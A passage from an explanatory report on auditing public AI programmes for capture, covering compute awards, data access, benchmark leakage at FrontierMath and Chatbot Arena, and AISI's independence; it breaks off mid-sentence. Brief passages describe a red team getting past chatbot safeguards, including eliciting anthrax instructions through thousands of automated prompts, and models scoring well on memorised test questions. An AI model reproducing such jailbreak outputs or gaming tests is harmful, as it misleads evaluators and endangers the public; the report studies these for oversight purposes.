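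The pilot's call also warned applicants to leave out proprietary information, because staff from several participating sites would read their requests. Some of the pilot's providers are companies, so an auditor should ask whether company employees read the requests and whether they scored any.

India publishes more detail about each award. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* has columns for the applicant, organisation, number and type of chips, supplier, subsidy and project length. It puts total subsidies at about ₹13.3 billion. Ministers also publish totals. By March 2026 IndiaAI had approved 190 projects, including 78 run by government bodies, 46 by start-ups and small firms, and 27 by researchers or academic institutions, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026). By August the totals had risen to 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours,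 according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

The GPU-hour total appears to leave out at least one very large award. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that the developer Sarvam received 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for a project costing ₹2.47 billion. The website veda.ng, citing Indian press reports, gives the period as six months. Running every chip for that long would take about 18 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the total for all 237 projects. The cost supports this estimate, because it works out at roughly ₹138 an hour, close to the tender price of ₹134 for an H100 on a monthly contract. The ministry may count awards for building large models separately, but an auditor would most want to see those awards.

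The public can read the rules of each route into Britain's AIRR and the names of some winners. University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* calls the start-ups that receive Sovereign AI's computing time "portfolio companies", so the state may own shares in some of them. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that India's government could also acquire part of a company it has supported, through financial instruments tied to the company's subsidised computing time. A government has a reason to favour an applicant it partly owns, so the auditor should mark these companies separately from those linked to an official.

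| Programme | What the public can see | What that record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | Lead researcher, institution, title and abstract | Hours for each award, scores, rejected applicants |
| IndiaAI | Applicant, chips, supplier, subsidy and duration | Hours used, scores, rejected applicants |
| AIRR | Rules and limits for each route; names of some start-ups | Hours used, scores, rejected applicants |

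These records also omit queue priority and overrides. An outsider can estimate how concentrated the awards are, most easily in India, but cannot determine whether linked applicants win more often or how frequently officials depart from the ranking. No public figures on either question appear to exist for any of the three programmes.

### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers, measures how far a few recipients dominate. The auditor squares each recipient's percentage share and adds the results. If five laboratories receive 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 per cent of the hours, the index is:

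50² + 20² + 10² + 10² + 10² = 3,200

Five equal shares would give an index of 2,000, and a single recipient would give the maximum of 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal recipients that would produce the same result, here about three.

Programme rules can largely determine the index before anyone applies. In one competition, UKRI offered 8 million GPU-hours in awards of between 200,000 and 1 million. If it gave out all the hours, it had to fund between 8 and 40 projects, which would put the index between 250 and 1,250. A low index would therefore not have been evidence that the panel chose well. It is more informative to compare the actual index with the one the programme would have had if it had followed its reviewers' ranking exactly.

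The auditor should also calculate the index by beneficiary. Ten projects with 10 per cent each have an index of 1,000. If the same developer is a partner in four of them, counting those four together raises the index to 2,200.

The index can depend heavily on the date, as India's scheme shows. When Outlook Business reported on the scheme, total subsidies were about ₹1.12 billion and Sarvam's was ₹987 million. If the total includes Sarvam's award, the company had 88 per cent, which gives an index of at least 7,800. But the scheme was new, and Outlook Business expected three other companies to receive similar numbers of chips. Four equal shares would reduce the index to 2,500. Sarvam's award would be about 7 per cent of the ₹13.3 billion on IndiaAI's list.

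Later funding was also concentrated. Agarwal (2025), in *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost; BharatGen bags largest share*, reports that BharatGen, a project building models for Indian languages, received ₹9.9 billion of a tranche of about ₹15 billion. That tranche is larger than the total on IndiaAI's list, so either the list is older or the tranche pays for more than computing. India had openly decided to back a few teams to build national models, so these figures don't suggest capture. To check for it, an auditor would need to know how India chose the teams.

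Adding up hours can mislead if the chips differ. India advertises computing at around ₹65 an hour, but veda.ng found that this price applies to some entry-level chips, while an hour on a B200, one of Nvidia's most powerful, cost ₹323 in the same tender. A recipient with a fifth of all the hours could therefore have half the total value. EuroHPC JU counts resources in node-hours, and a node is a whole computer that may hold several chips. Some programmes give out credits for a company's cloud. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) notes that researchers can run any model on hardware they have been given, but can spend credits only on one vendor's platform. The auditor should keep credits separate and weight the remaining hours by price.

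### Comparing success rates

The odds of success are the number of winning applications divided by the number of losing ones. The odds ratio is the odds for linked applicants divided by the odds for everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that both groups had the same odds, and a ratio above 1 means that linked applicants did better.

In an invented programme, linked applicants win 25 of 40 bids and the others win 51 of 160. The linked applicants therefore have 15 losses and the others have 109:

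odds ratio = (25 / 15) / (51 / 109) ≈ 3.6

The success rates are about 63 per cent for linked applicants and 32 per cent for the others. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from roughly 1.7 to 7.3, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The programme's director replies that the linked applicants submitted better proposals. The auditor tests this by splitting the applications by review score.

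| Applications | Linked applicants | Others | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Won 25 of 40 | Won 51 of 160 | 3.6 |
| High scores | Won 24 of 30 | Won 40 of 50 | 1.0 |
| Low scores | Won 1 of 10 | Won 11 of 110 | 1.0 |

Within each score band, both groups won equally often, 80 per cent of the time in the high band and 10 per cent in the low band. Linked applicants did better overall because three quarters of them had high scores, compared with fewer than a third of the others.

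The auditor can clear the programme on the basis of this split only if the scores are fair. Suppose reviewers who used to work for Northway gave the scores and lifted 18 mediocre applications from its partners into the high band, so that only 12 of the 40 linked applications deserved a high score. With fair scoring and the same success rates, 12 high-scoring and 28 low-scoring applications would have won about 12 awards instead of 25. The bias would therefore account for about half of the linked applicants' success. The table would look exactly the same, because comparing only applications with the same score hides any bias in the scoring.

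An honest difference in quality and a biased score produce identical tables, so the auditor needs new scores. One way to get them is to:

1. Draw a random sample from all the applications, for example 30 linked and 30 others, including losers.
2. Remove names, institutions and anything else that identifies the applicants.
3. Have outside reviewers with no link to the programme or the developer score them on the original scale.
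4. Compare how far the two groups' average scores change.

Suppose the average score of the linked applications falls from 7.8 to 6.6 out of 10, and that of the others from 6.4 to 6.2. The new reviewers are slightly stricter with everyone, but the linked applications' average fell by one point more. If the changes in individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that extra drop runs from about 0.2 to 1.8 points. This is decent evidence that the original scores favoured the linked applications, but it doesn't show precisely by how much.

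The sample has to include rejected applications as well as successful ones. Some applications succeed partly because their first reviewers happened to be generous, so successful applications would tend to score lower on a second reading even in an honest programme. Even with names removed, a specialist may recognise a laboratory from its methods. And if the criteria themselves favour Northway, as "industry-standard tools" did in the earlier example, blind reviewers who apply them will favour it too. To check for this, the auditor can ask the reviewers for another score based only on the purpose in the charter.

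The auditor should also compare applicants from the same round where possible, because the available computing time changes between rounds. ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a page from an American supercomputing centre, describes monthly reviews for the NAIRR pilot. A linked applicant who won in a quiet month may have had no advantage over an applicant who lost in a busy one.

### Counting overrides

The override rate is the share of awards that went to applicants who ranked too low to receive one. In the invented programme, 12 of the 76 awards went to low-scoring applications, while 16 high-scoring applications lost. If officials overrode the ranking for all 12, the override rate is about 16 per cent.

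Only one of those 12 winners was linked, so overrides do not explain the linked applicants' success, and the auditor should concentrate on the scores. The 12 awards may also have ordinary explanations, such as a small project fitting into hours that a larger one could not use. Each award should have a reason written down at the time of the decision, and the auditor should ask who lost out because of the award.

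A low override rate can hide a large transfer of computing time. If officials override 2 of 50 awards, the rate is 4 per cent, but those two awards could account for 1.2 million of the programme's 4 million hours, or 30 per cent, so it helps to calculate the rate by hours as well as by award. A rate of zero doesn't rule out capture either, since someone who controls the scores has no need to override them.

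### Warning signs from public procurement

Researchers have much better data on government contracts than on computing awards, because European governments must publish larger contracts in a standard form. *Uncovering High-Level Corruption* (Mihály Fazekas and Gábor Kocsis, 2020) used official data on 2.8 million contracts from 28 European countries between 2009 and 2014 to look for unjustified restrictions on access to contracts that favour a chosen bidder. An auditor would worry about similar favouritism in a panel that allocates computing time.

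Fazekas and Kocsis calculated two measures for individual contracts. The first is whether a contract in a competitive market attracted only one bid. The second combines several warning signs into a score, including failure to publish a call for tenders, a closed procedure and a very short time to bid. The national averages of both measures were consistent with established indicators of corruption. Many of those indicators depend on people's perceptions, so the agreement is helpful but not conclusive.

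An auditor could record similar signs for each computing call: how many eligible applicants it attracted, how many days it stayed open, how much of the score depended on reviewers' discretion and how long the decision took. Sovereign AI's first competition was open for about a week, so it would look risky on the second sign. But the procurement score would need adjusting for computing calls. Only a few laboratories may be able to use thousands of chips at once, so a call for very large projects might attract one applicant for good reasons. These signs can help an auditor choose which of 40 calls to read in full.

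### Favouritism in research grants

Research grants are a closer parallel, because expert panels score proposals from people they may know. In *Nepotism and Sexism in Peer-Review* (1997), Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold studied 114 fellowship applications to the Swedish Medical Research Council. The council refused to release the reviewers' scores until a court ruled that they were public documents. After allowing for publications and other differences, Wennerås and Wold found that applicants affiliated with a committee member scored about 0.22 points higher for competence on a scale of 0 to 4.

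The committee members affiliated with those applicants had not scored them. Their colleagues had given the higher marks, so recusal did not remove the advantage. An auditor of a computing panel should therefore include every applicant with a link to a panel member in the score comparison, even if that member left the room.

*Persistent Nepotism in Peer-Review* (Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten, 2008) repeated the exercise with later applications to the Swedish council. Applicants with a link to a reviewer still received a bonus of about 15 per cent on their scores. Women, who had scored lower than men in the earlier study, no longer did.

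*Social Ties and Favoritism in Chinese Science* (2018), by Raymond Fisman, Jing Shi and colleagues, examined elections to China's national academies of science and engineering. Candidates from the same hometown as a member of the selection committee were 39 per cent more likely to be elected, and the whole advantage came from the stage that included a meeting in person. Elected candidates with such a tie were half as likely as other elected candidates to have a high-impact publication. Membership is an honour rather than a grant, although it tends to bring more funding to a scientist's institution. An auditor of computing time awards could look for favouritism at the discussion stage by comparing a panel's written scores with its ranking after discussion.

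Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) examined roughly 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found that reviewers were biased in favour of work in their own area but were also better at judging its quality. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so replacing them with impartial outsiders could have made funding decisions worse.

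Her result is a reason for caution about blind rescoring. A former Northway engineer may give a partner's proposal a high score because she knows that the method works, while an outsider who doesn't know this may mark it down. Later results can help distinguish such knowledge from favouritism. If linked projects that the outsiders marked down finish on time and produce useful work, the insider probably knew something the outsiders didn't. If they do worse than rejected projects that found computing time elsewhere, favouritism becomes more plausible. Many programmes will have too few projects for a firm answer, and results may take years.

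### Misuse that allocation lists miss

#### Idle time

Even a complete list of awards would show only what people were entitled to use, which can be far more than they actually use, as in India. *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), from the think tank Takshashila Institution, counted just over 300 users of the government's computing portal, and 15,114 chips in use out of around 40,000. Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) put the share in use lower, at a fifth.

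The two may be counting different things. According to veda.ng, the Economic Times reported that suppliers had committed 33,099 chips, that IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them to users, and that users were running 7,418. The assigned chips are 38 per cent of the total, the same share as in Takshashila's figures, while the running chips are 22 per cent. The figures come from a letter to suppliers that the ministry had not published, so they still rest on press reports. If they are right, about 5,200 chips were assigned to users but not running.

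Telecomlive attributes idle chips to slow allocation, long deployment times and users' lack of money, all of which can occur without dishonesty. Idle time deserves a closer look when the same recipient repeatedly reserves far more than it uses, has its award renewed anyway and has competitors on the waiting list. A company could then benefit from keeping chips from its competitors, even if it never runs a job. IndiaAI's list gives each recipient's start deadline, so an auditor can check whether those that missed it lost their awards. Winners of Britain's latest open competition face usage quotas throughout their projects, which should make hoarding harder.

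#### Resale

Subsidised computing time is worth more than its users pay, so some of them may be tempted to resell it. At the Indian tender price of ₹134 an hour for an H100, a user with a 40 per cent subsidy pays about ₹80. If a start-up won 100,000 hours and resold them at the full tender price, it would make about ₹5.4 million, but the allocation list would still show it receiving the hours it was awarded. An auditor might notice accounts that belong to nobody on the project team, or jobs unrelated to the proposal.

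Suppliers are in a different position because they own the chips. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that companies selected to supply the Indian scheme may also sell computing time to customers abroad. Selling spare capacity is ordinary business, so the auditor only needs to compare the supplier's invoices with its scheduler logs to check that the government did not pay for hours sold to someone else.

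#### Academic projects that serve a company

A university can also win computing time for work that mainly benefits a developer. In another invented example, a university laboratory receives 200,000 hours to study how language models handle medical questions. Northway pays two of the laboratory's researchers, supplies the model and receives all the test results six months before anyone else. The laboratory publishes an honest paper. The allocation list shows a university doing medical research, although Northway has received what amounts to free product testing.

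Some such work may be worth supporting, since the public gets the paper and perhaps a safer model. The auditor has to check whether the programme allows such work and whether the applicants disclosed Northway's role. The NAIRR pilot's first call required all results to be open and publishable. Under the same call, researchers who expected to produce commercial intellectual property were to deal directly with computing providers that could accommodate it, so the providers may hold any record of those arrangements.

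Logs are of limited help here because they show that a job occupied 64 chips for ten hours, but usually not why. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how to ensure that researchers use computing time for its stated purpose among the field's unsolved problems. For now, an auditor can compare the proposal with the final report, the laboratory's contracts and the authors' declared funding. The auditor can also ask the researchers who else received their data, and when.

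## Checking who has access to public data and test questions

An hour of computing time can be used only once, but people can copy a file and leave the original intact. A public body can therefore lose most of the value of its data or test questions even when no files are missing. The auditor has to find out who else has a copy, when they got it and on what terms.

A public dataset loses value to everyone else when one company gets exclusive or early access. In a hypothetical example, a government spends two years preparing 2 million court judgments for use in AI. The terms on its website are the same for everyone, but a company called Northway receives the data in January and the public receives it in September. By September, Northway is already selling a legal assistant trained on the judgments. Making Northway delete its copy would achieve little, because it has already trained its model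 on the data.

A held-out test set consists of questions that an evaluation body keeps from developers so that nobody can train a model on them. It loses its value when a developer whose model is due for testing gets the questions. The model may then reproduce memorized answers, and its score no longer measures how well it would handle a new problem.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In September 2015 the Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust, which manages a London hospital, signed an agreement with Google UK Limited, an affiliate of DeepMind. DeepMind would process about 1.6 million partial records identifying patients who had come for treatment in the previous five years, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*. The trust was testing Streams, an app designed to detect acute kidney injury and alert staff.

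The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) reports that the trust fell short of the Act in at least four respects and had not adequately told patients that it would use their records in safety tests. No one had replaced the patients' identifying details with codes.

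The regulator could have fined the trust up to £500,000, SecurityWeek reported, but asked it to make changes instead. The trust had to establish a legal basis for the project, explain how it would protect confidentiality in future trials, assess the effect on privacy and commission an audit. DeepMind faced no specific requirements, because the law made the trust responsible for the data.

The ruling establishes that administrators gave a company patient data unlawfully, but it does not establish capture. Under data protection law, the transfer was unlawful whether or not the people who signed had links to DeepMind or stood to gain. They may have wanted only a faster way to detect failing kidneys. An auditor of a similar case would ask why a safety test needed so many records, and would check whether the privacy assessment was written before the transfer, since a later one could not have influenced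 it.

### What current agreements allow

In December 2025 the British government signed a much broader agreement with the same company, now Google DeepMind. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) runs for 36 months and is not legally binding. It bars the two sides from processing personal data between them without a separate data-sharing agreement. It also provides that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in future competitions for government work. AISI has its own research agreement with the company that includes shared access to data.

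Under the memorandum, Google DeepMind is to help the government and British scientists "identify priorities for AI-ready datasets" in fields such as fusion energy. The company gets no right to any particular dataset, but it does get a say at a control point, the choice of which data to prepare first. Its advice may be excellent, and a dataset open to everyone would help its rivals too. To check for bias towards the company, an auditor could compare the datasets it suggested with those the government paid for and those other people wanted. Some of the evidence should exist, since DSIT's *National Data Library* (2026) mentions a survey asking innovators across the economy which public data they needed.

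DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, signed in July 2025, has no clause on access to public data. It does envisage joint work on using AI throughout government, and a later project might well need data.

Britain's National Data Library is so far mostly a catalogue. By October 2026 its staff had published more than 70 pages of selected public datasets. *The National Data Library roadmap* (2026) puts hosting data and providing exchange tools outside the current scope, and it mentions no special terms for developers. Departments still hold most of the files, so an auditor would look there for signs that developers got early access.

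The Health Data Research Service needs closer attention. The government and the Wellcome Trust are putting up to £600 million into it, and it was due to begin work by December 2026. When it is fully running in 2030, researchers will reach regional and national health datasets through a single secure access point. A secure system can stop a company from copying patient records, but the company may still be able to leave with a model trained on them, so the access rules should state whether this is allowed.

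Chile's agreement with OpenAI, signed in November 2026, caused a dispute partly because the government did not publish its details at the time. Gael Yeomans, an opposition deputy, formally requested the text, according to Infobae's *Gobierno de Kast firma acuerdo con OpenAI y genera dudas* (2026). She objected that a joint committee would set priorities and choose the first agencies and uses, which would let a supplier help define the state's needs before any tender. She also pointed out that Chile had postponed its new data protection law until December 2027.

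The newspaper El Mercurio later obtained the three-page text. According to Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026), the joint group can recommend projects but cannot approve contracts or commit money. The ministry says that training for officials will use only open and synthetic data. La Nación's *Ministra Lincolao defiende acuerdo con OpenAI y descarta intercambio de datos* (2026) reports that the science minister, Ximena Lincolao, told critics that the state hands over data through a purchase or a tender, and that a memorandum involves no exchange. If so, the most important terms, on privacy and security, do not exist yet, because the two sides would have to settle them separately for each project.

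The US Department of Energy (DOE)'s *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI among the partners in the Genesis Mission, a programme that applies AI to science. A sample contract, DOE's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612*, refers to combining the department's "unique data assets" with outside development work. OpenAI says its agreement with the department sets up information sharing and leaves specific projects to possible later agreements.

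An auditor who has read only the memorandum has therefore barely started. In each later contract, the useful clauses are the ones that settle:

- which records the company receives, and whether anyone else can have them;
- the date it receives them, and the date others do;
- whether it may keep a model trained on them after deleting the records;
- who can extend the agreement or add more data.

### FrontierMath

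The clearest accounts of developers gaining access to test material are about two privately run projects, FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena. A public evaluation body could lose control of its questions in the same ways, though neither case is evidence that anyone has captured one.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of them, and has access to the problems and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50. It was to receive only the problems for those 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the result, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else.

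Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December, along with a record FrontierMath score. Epoch still did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them until after a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that the people who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch conceded that its contract had never stopped it from telling the writers that an AI company was the sponsor.

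OpenAI has denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o3, and Epoch described a verbal agreement that the company would not train on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that he also said Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the holdout set, which Epoch was still developing at the time.

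There is proof of access and of late disclosure, but none that anyone misused the problems. An auditor of a public institute should ask for such promises in writing, because verbal ones are very hard to enforce. Withholding the solutions to the 50 holdout problems makes cheating expensive but still possible, since a company that has the problems could pay mathematicians to solve them.

### Chatbot Arena

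Visitors to Chatbot Arena type in a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength π and assumes that model i beats model j with probability:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the scores were unfair because the published results were not a representative sample of each model's performance. They combined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site to look for anonymous models that companies were testing before release, and found 27 from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A company could test many versions and publish only the best score.

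Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are the same. Suppose a company enters ten identical copies of a model, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 15 points above the model's true score. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model on the real site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

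They also estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the site's data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together accounted for 29.7 per cent. To find out whether such data helps, the team trained three versions of a small model, with 0, 30 and 70 per cent of the training examples drawn from the site. Each version answered 500 of the site's harder prompts, and an AI judge compared its answers with those of a Llama model. The versions won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent of the comparisons, respectively. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent, so the extra data made the model better at Arena-style prompts without improving its general knowledge.

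LMArena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said that their testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could enter several versions if there was capacity. They put the boost from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would disappear as new votes arrived. They also said that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores did not really differ, and that the training experiment used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters.

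The reply about margins of error is correct, but a company that may choose between two noisy scores will still choose the higher one. The size of the boost is less certain. Singh and colleagues estimated it by simulation, and their paper gives about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had to assume. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer with models on the site, and LMArena had an interest in defending its leaderboard. The scores of the private versions would help settle the dispute, but the researchers did not have them.

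The site, now called Arena, still lets companies test several unreleased versions and gives them conversation data from those tests. If a company later releases one of these models, its score remains preliminary until enough new votes arrive, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. This should remove much of the luck from the score, but it does not equalize access to the data. An auditor of a public institute can request a list of every attempt each developer made, including any it withdrew.

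### Access logs and marker strings

The auditor should begin with the log of who opened, copied or exported the question file. The dates matter because a copy made after a developer finished training a model could not have affected that model. A log cannot show that somebody photographed a screen. If the institute keeps no log, that is a serious security finding, but it is not evidence for or against a leak.

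Testing a model can disclose the questions to its developer. Singh and colleagues note that a company that runs its own model for the Arena can collect every prompt the site sends it. An evaluation body that sends its questions to a developer's servers faces the same risk, so held-out questions may no longer be secret after their first use. The auditor should check whether the contract forbids the developer from storing or reading the prompts, and whether anyone has verified that the developer complies. The body can avoid the problem by running the model on its own machines, if the developer agrees.

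A marker string is a long random code hidden in a file. If the institute puts a different code in each recipient's copy, it can later give a model the first half of a code and ask for the rest. If 16 characters are missing, each drawn from 16 symbols, a single guess has about a 1 in 18 billion billion chance of being right, so a correct answer is very strong evidence that text from that copy reached the training data.

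If a model can't reproduce the code published with a set of test questions, that is weak evidence that it wasn't trained on them. The developer may have removed the code before training, someone may have copied the questions without it, or the code may have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to reproduce it.

### Fresh questions of the same difficulty

A model that has memorised a test should do worse on new questions that are equally hard. The best way to prepare for this check is to write all the questions together:

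1. Write 400 questions and choose 200 at random for ordinary use.
2. Lock away the other 200, and send them to no developer.
3. When a suspicion arises, run the model on both sets with the same settings.
4. Have people who do not know which set a question came from mark the answers.

Choosing the questions at random makes it unlikely that one set is much harder than the other. If the institute did not keep a reserve, it has to write new questions and match their difficulty to that of the old ones by testing both sets on human experts or on older models that could not have seen either.

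In an invented example, Northway's model answers 85 per cent of 200 accessible questions correctly and 70 per cent of 200 fresh ones. The standard error of the 15-point gap is:

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 200 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.041, or 4.1 points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 8 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 23 points. This excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. With only 50 questions in each set, the interval for the same gap would run from about −1 to 31, and the auditor could not rule out chance. Small holdout sets like FrontierMath's have this drawback.

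The gap could also arise because the fresh questions are harder. Testing a second model, from a developer that never had access, helps to check this.

| Model | Accessible questions | Fresh questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northway's | 85% | 70% | 15 points |
| Comparison model | 72% | 70% | 2 points |

The comparison model scored about the same on both sets, so 13 points of Northway's gap remain unexplained. The interval for those 13 points is wide, from about 1 to 25 if the four scores are treated as independent, so it makes sense to test several comparison models. If all their scores dropped by about 15 points, the evidence against Northway would disappear.

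A gap that survives this check is good evidence that the model was exposed to the accessible questions or close copies of them. Training on similar material is a less likely explanation, because it should help with both sets. But the absence of a gap doesn't rule out exposure, since both sets may have leaked.

The scores cannot show how the exposure happened. A question writer may have posted some of the problems online, where Northway's software collected them along with millions of other pages. A tester may have pasted them into a chatbot, or Northway may have stored the prompts from an earlier test. An official who hoped for a job at Northway may have emailed the file to the company. All four could produce the same scores of 85 and 70 per cent, but only the last would clearly involve an insider serving a developer.

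Suppose the model also completes the code hidden in the deputy director's copy, and the log shows that she exported the file in March. The leak then very probably involves her copy, but someone may have taken it from her laptop. Or she may have sent it herself for a defensible reason, such as to let Northway's engineers check whether a faulty question had caused a wrong mark. Her emails and Northway's are more likely than further testing to establish what happened. Whatever they show, the institute should withdraw the 200 accessible questions and base its report on the fresh ones.

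## Checking whether evaluations are free of the companies evaluated

Fresh questions stop a developer from training its model for a test, but the developer can still affect the result. It owns the model, decides who may use it before release, and often learns the findings before the public does. An auditor can follow one evaluation from the request for access to the published report and note each point where the developer had input. Most of this contact will be ordinary cooperation, so the auditor also has to check whether any of it changed the findings.

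AISI is a good main case because it is, according to press reports, the best-funded public body of its kind, and because journalists and members of parliament have examined it closely.

### From access to publication

The developer decides whether to hand over a model and which version to provide. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that AISI has no legal power to demand a model and relies on the companies' goodwill. Companies keep adjusting a model until its release, so even a careful test of an early version may be a poor guide to the product. The auditor should compare the version tested with the version released and ask what changed.

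The developer can also limit the testers' time. The Indian Express reports that AISI's red team, the staff who simulate attacks on AI models, needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot. Suppose that six hours is the average time it takes to find such a weakness, and that the testers have the same chance of success in each further hour. The probability that they find it within t hours is:

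P = 1 − e^(−t/6)

Evaluators would find the weakness 28 per cent of the time with two hours on the model, 63 per cent with six hours and 95 per cent with 18. If a developer allowed only two hours, the evaluators would usually report, truthfully, that they had found no weakness.

Limits on tools have a similar effect. In another AISI test, a chatbot gave the red team instructions for making anthrax only after an algorithm had sent it thousands of prompts. A cap on prompts could have kept the team from finding this problem. If a report records no problems, the auditor should check how many hours the testers had, how many prompts they sent and what the developer forbade.

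AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to a Bloomberg column in Mint, and the institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Some of this secrecy protects the public. The auditor should ask for every agreement with a developer and check whether it lets the company block publication of a finding or only comment on it.

A dispute over a private tester's report shows how hard it is to judge a redaction from outside. In October 2026 METR reported on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but the public version omitted some passages. Liam Byrne, whose parliamentary committee now also covers science and innovation, asked the company for the full text. Anthropic refused because the passages contained commercially sensitive information that could help other developers move faster. Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report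 on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted this as a reason not to publish the full text, but not as a reason to keep it from his committee even in confidence. Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, so it may not have wanted to hide them, but only someone who has read the missing passages can confirm that.

Developers may also see findings, or whole drafts, before publication. AISI tells companies about the problems it finds so that they can fix them, and ministers present this as one of its main benefits in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Early access also lets developers correct real mistakes. The auditor should separate changes of emphasis from these corrections and from cuts that deny attackers useful details. A series of softened phrases proves little, because companies seldom ask for harsher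 ones. The auditor can learn more from how often the institute agreed to such requests, whether it agreed more readily for one company, and what evidence the company offered.

A developer that can't change the wording of an evaluation report may still benefit from a delay in its publication. If the report comes out a month after the model, many customers will already have chosen.

### AISI's money and staff

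The Indian Express puts the government's support for AISI at £360 million, while Mint gives £240 million in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. The £360 million may cover a longer period. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV, puts the US centre's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's. In November 2026 the British government announced another £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* does not specify how much of this is for AISI.

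Taxpayers fund AISI, so no developer can threaten to withhold its fee, but ministers can influence it. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The press release, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced a new agreement with Anthropic. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* reports that the Sovereign AI unit, not AISI, made that agreement.

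Ministers changed AISI's scope openly, so the change does not count as a departure from its purpose under the four tests for capture. But the department responsible for AISI, which tested Anthropic's models, also wanted Anthropic as a partner. An auditor should ask whether officials who worked on the partnership saw test results early or commented on a draft.

AISI has roughly 100 employees from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Staff below senior leadership earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down far more from AI companies. Some people call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests an eventual return to industry. The auditor can add each tester's past and later employers to the evaluation records to see whether the people who led tests of a company's models worked for that company before or afterwards.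 An institute could let a former OpenAI engineer advise on an OpenAI model, since she may know where to look for weaknesses, but have someone else decide how serious the findings are.

### Jade Leung's appointment

According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before she joined the institute, where she became chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) describes a job split between Downing Street and AISI, with a brief that included helping Britain benefit from AI.

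On 23 September 2026 the government announced that Jade Leung would leave both her full-time roles at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She would become AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The announcement, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), does not mention OpenAI or list any of her financial interests.

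Her old job is only a link, and an old one, since she helped to set up AISI. Her red team also broke OpenAI's safeguards while she was chief technology officer, which counts against the idea that she protected the company. An auditor would still want to know:

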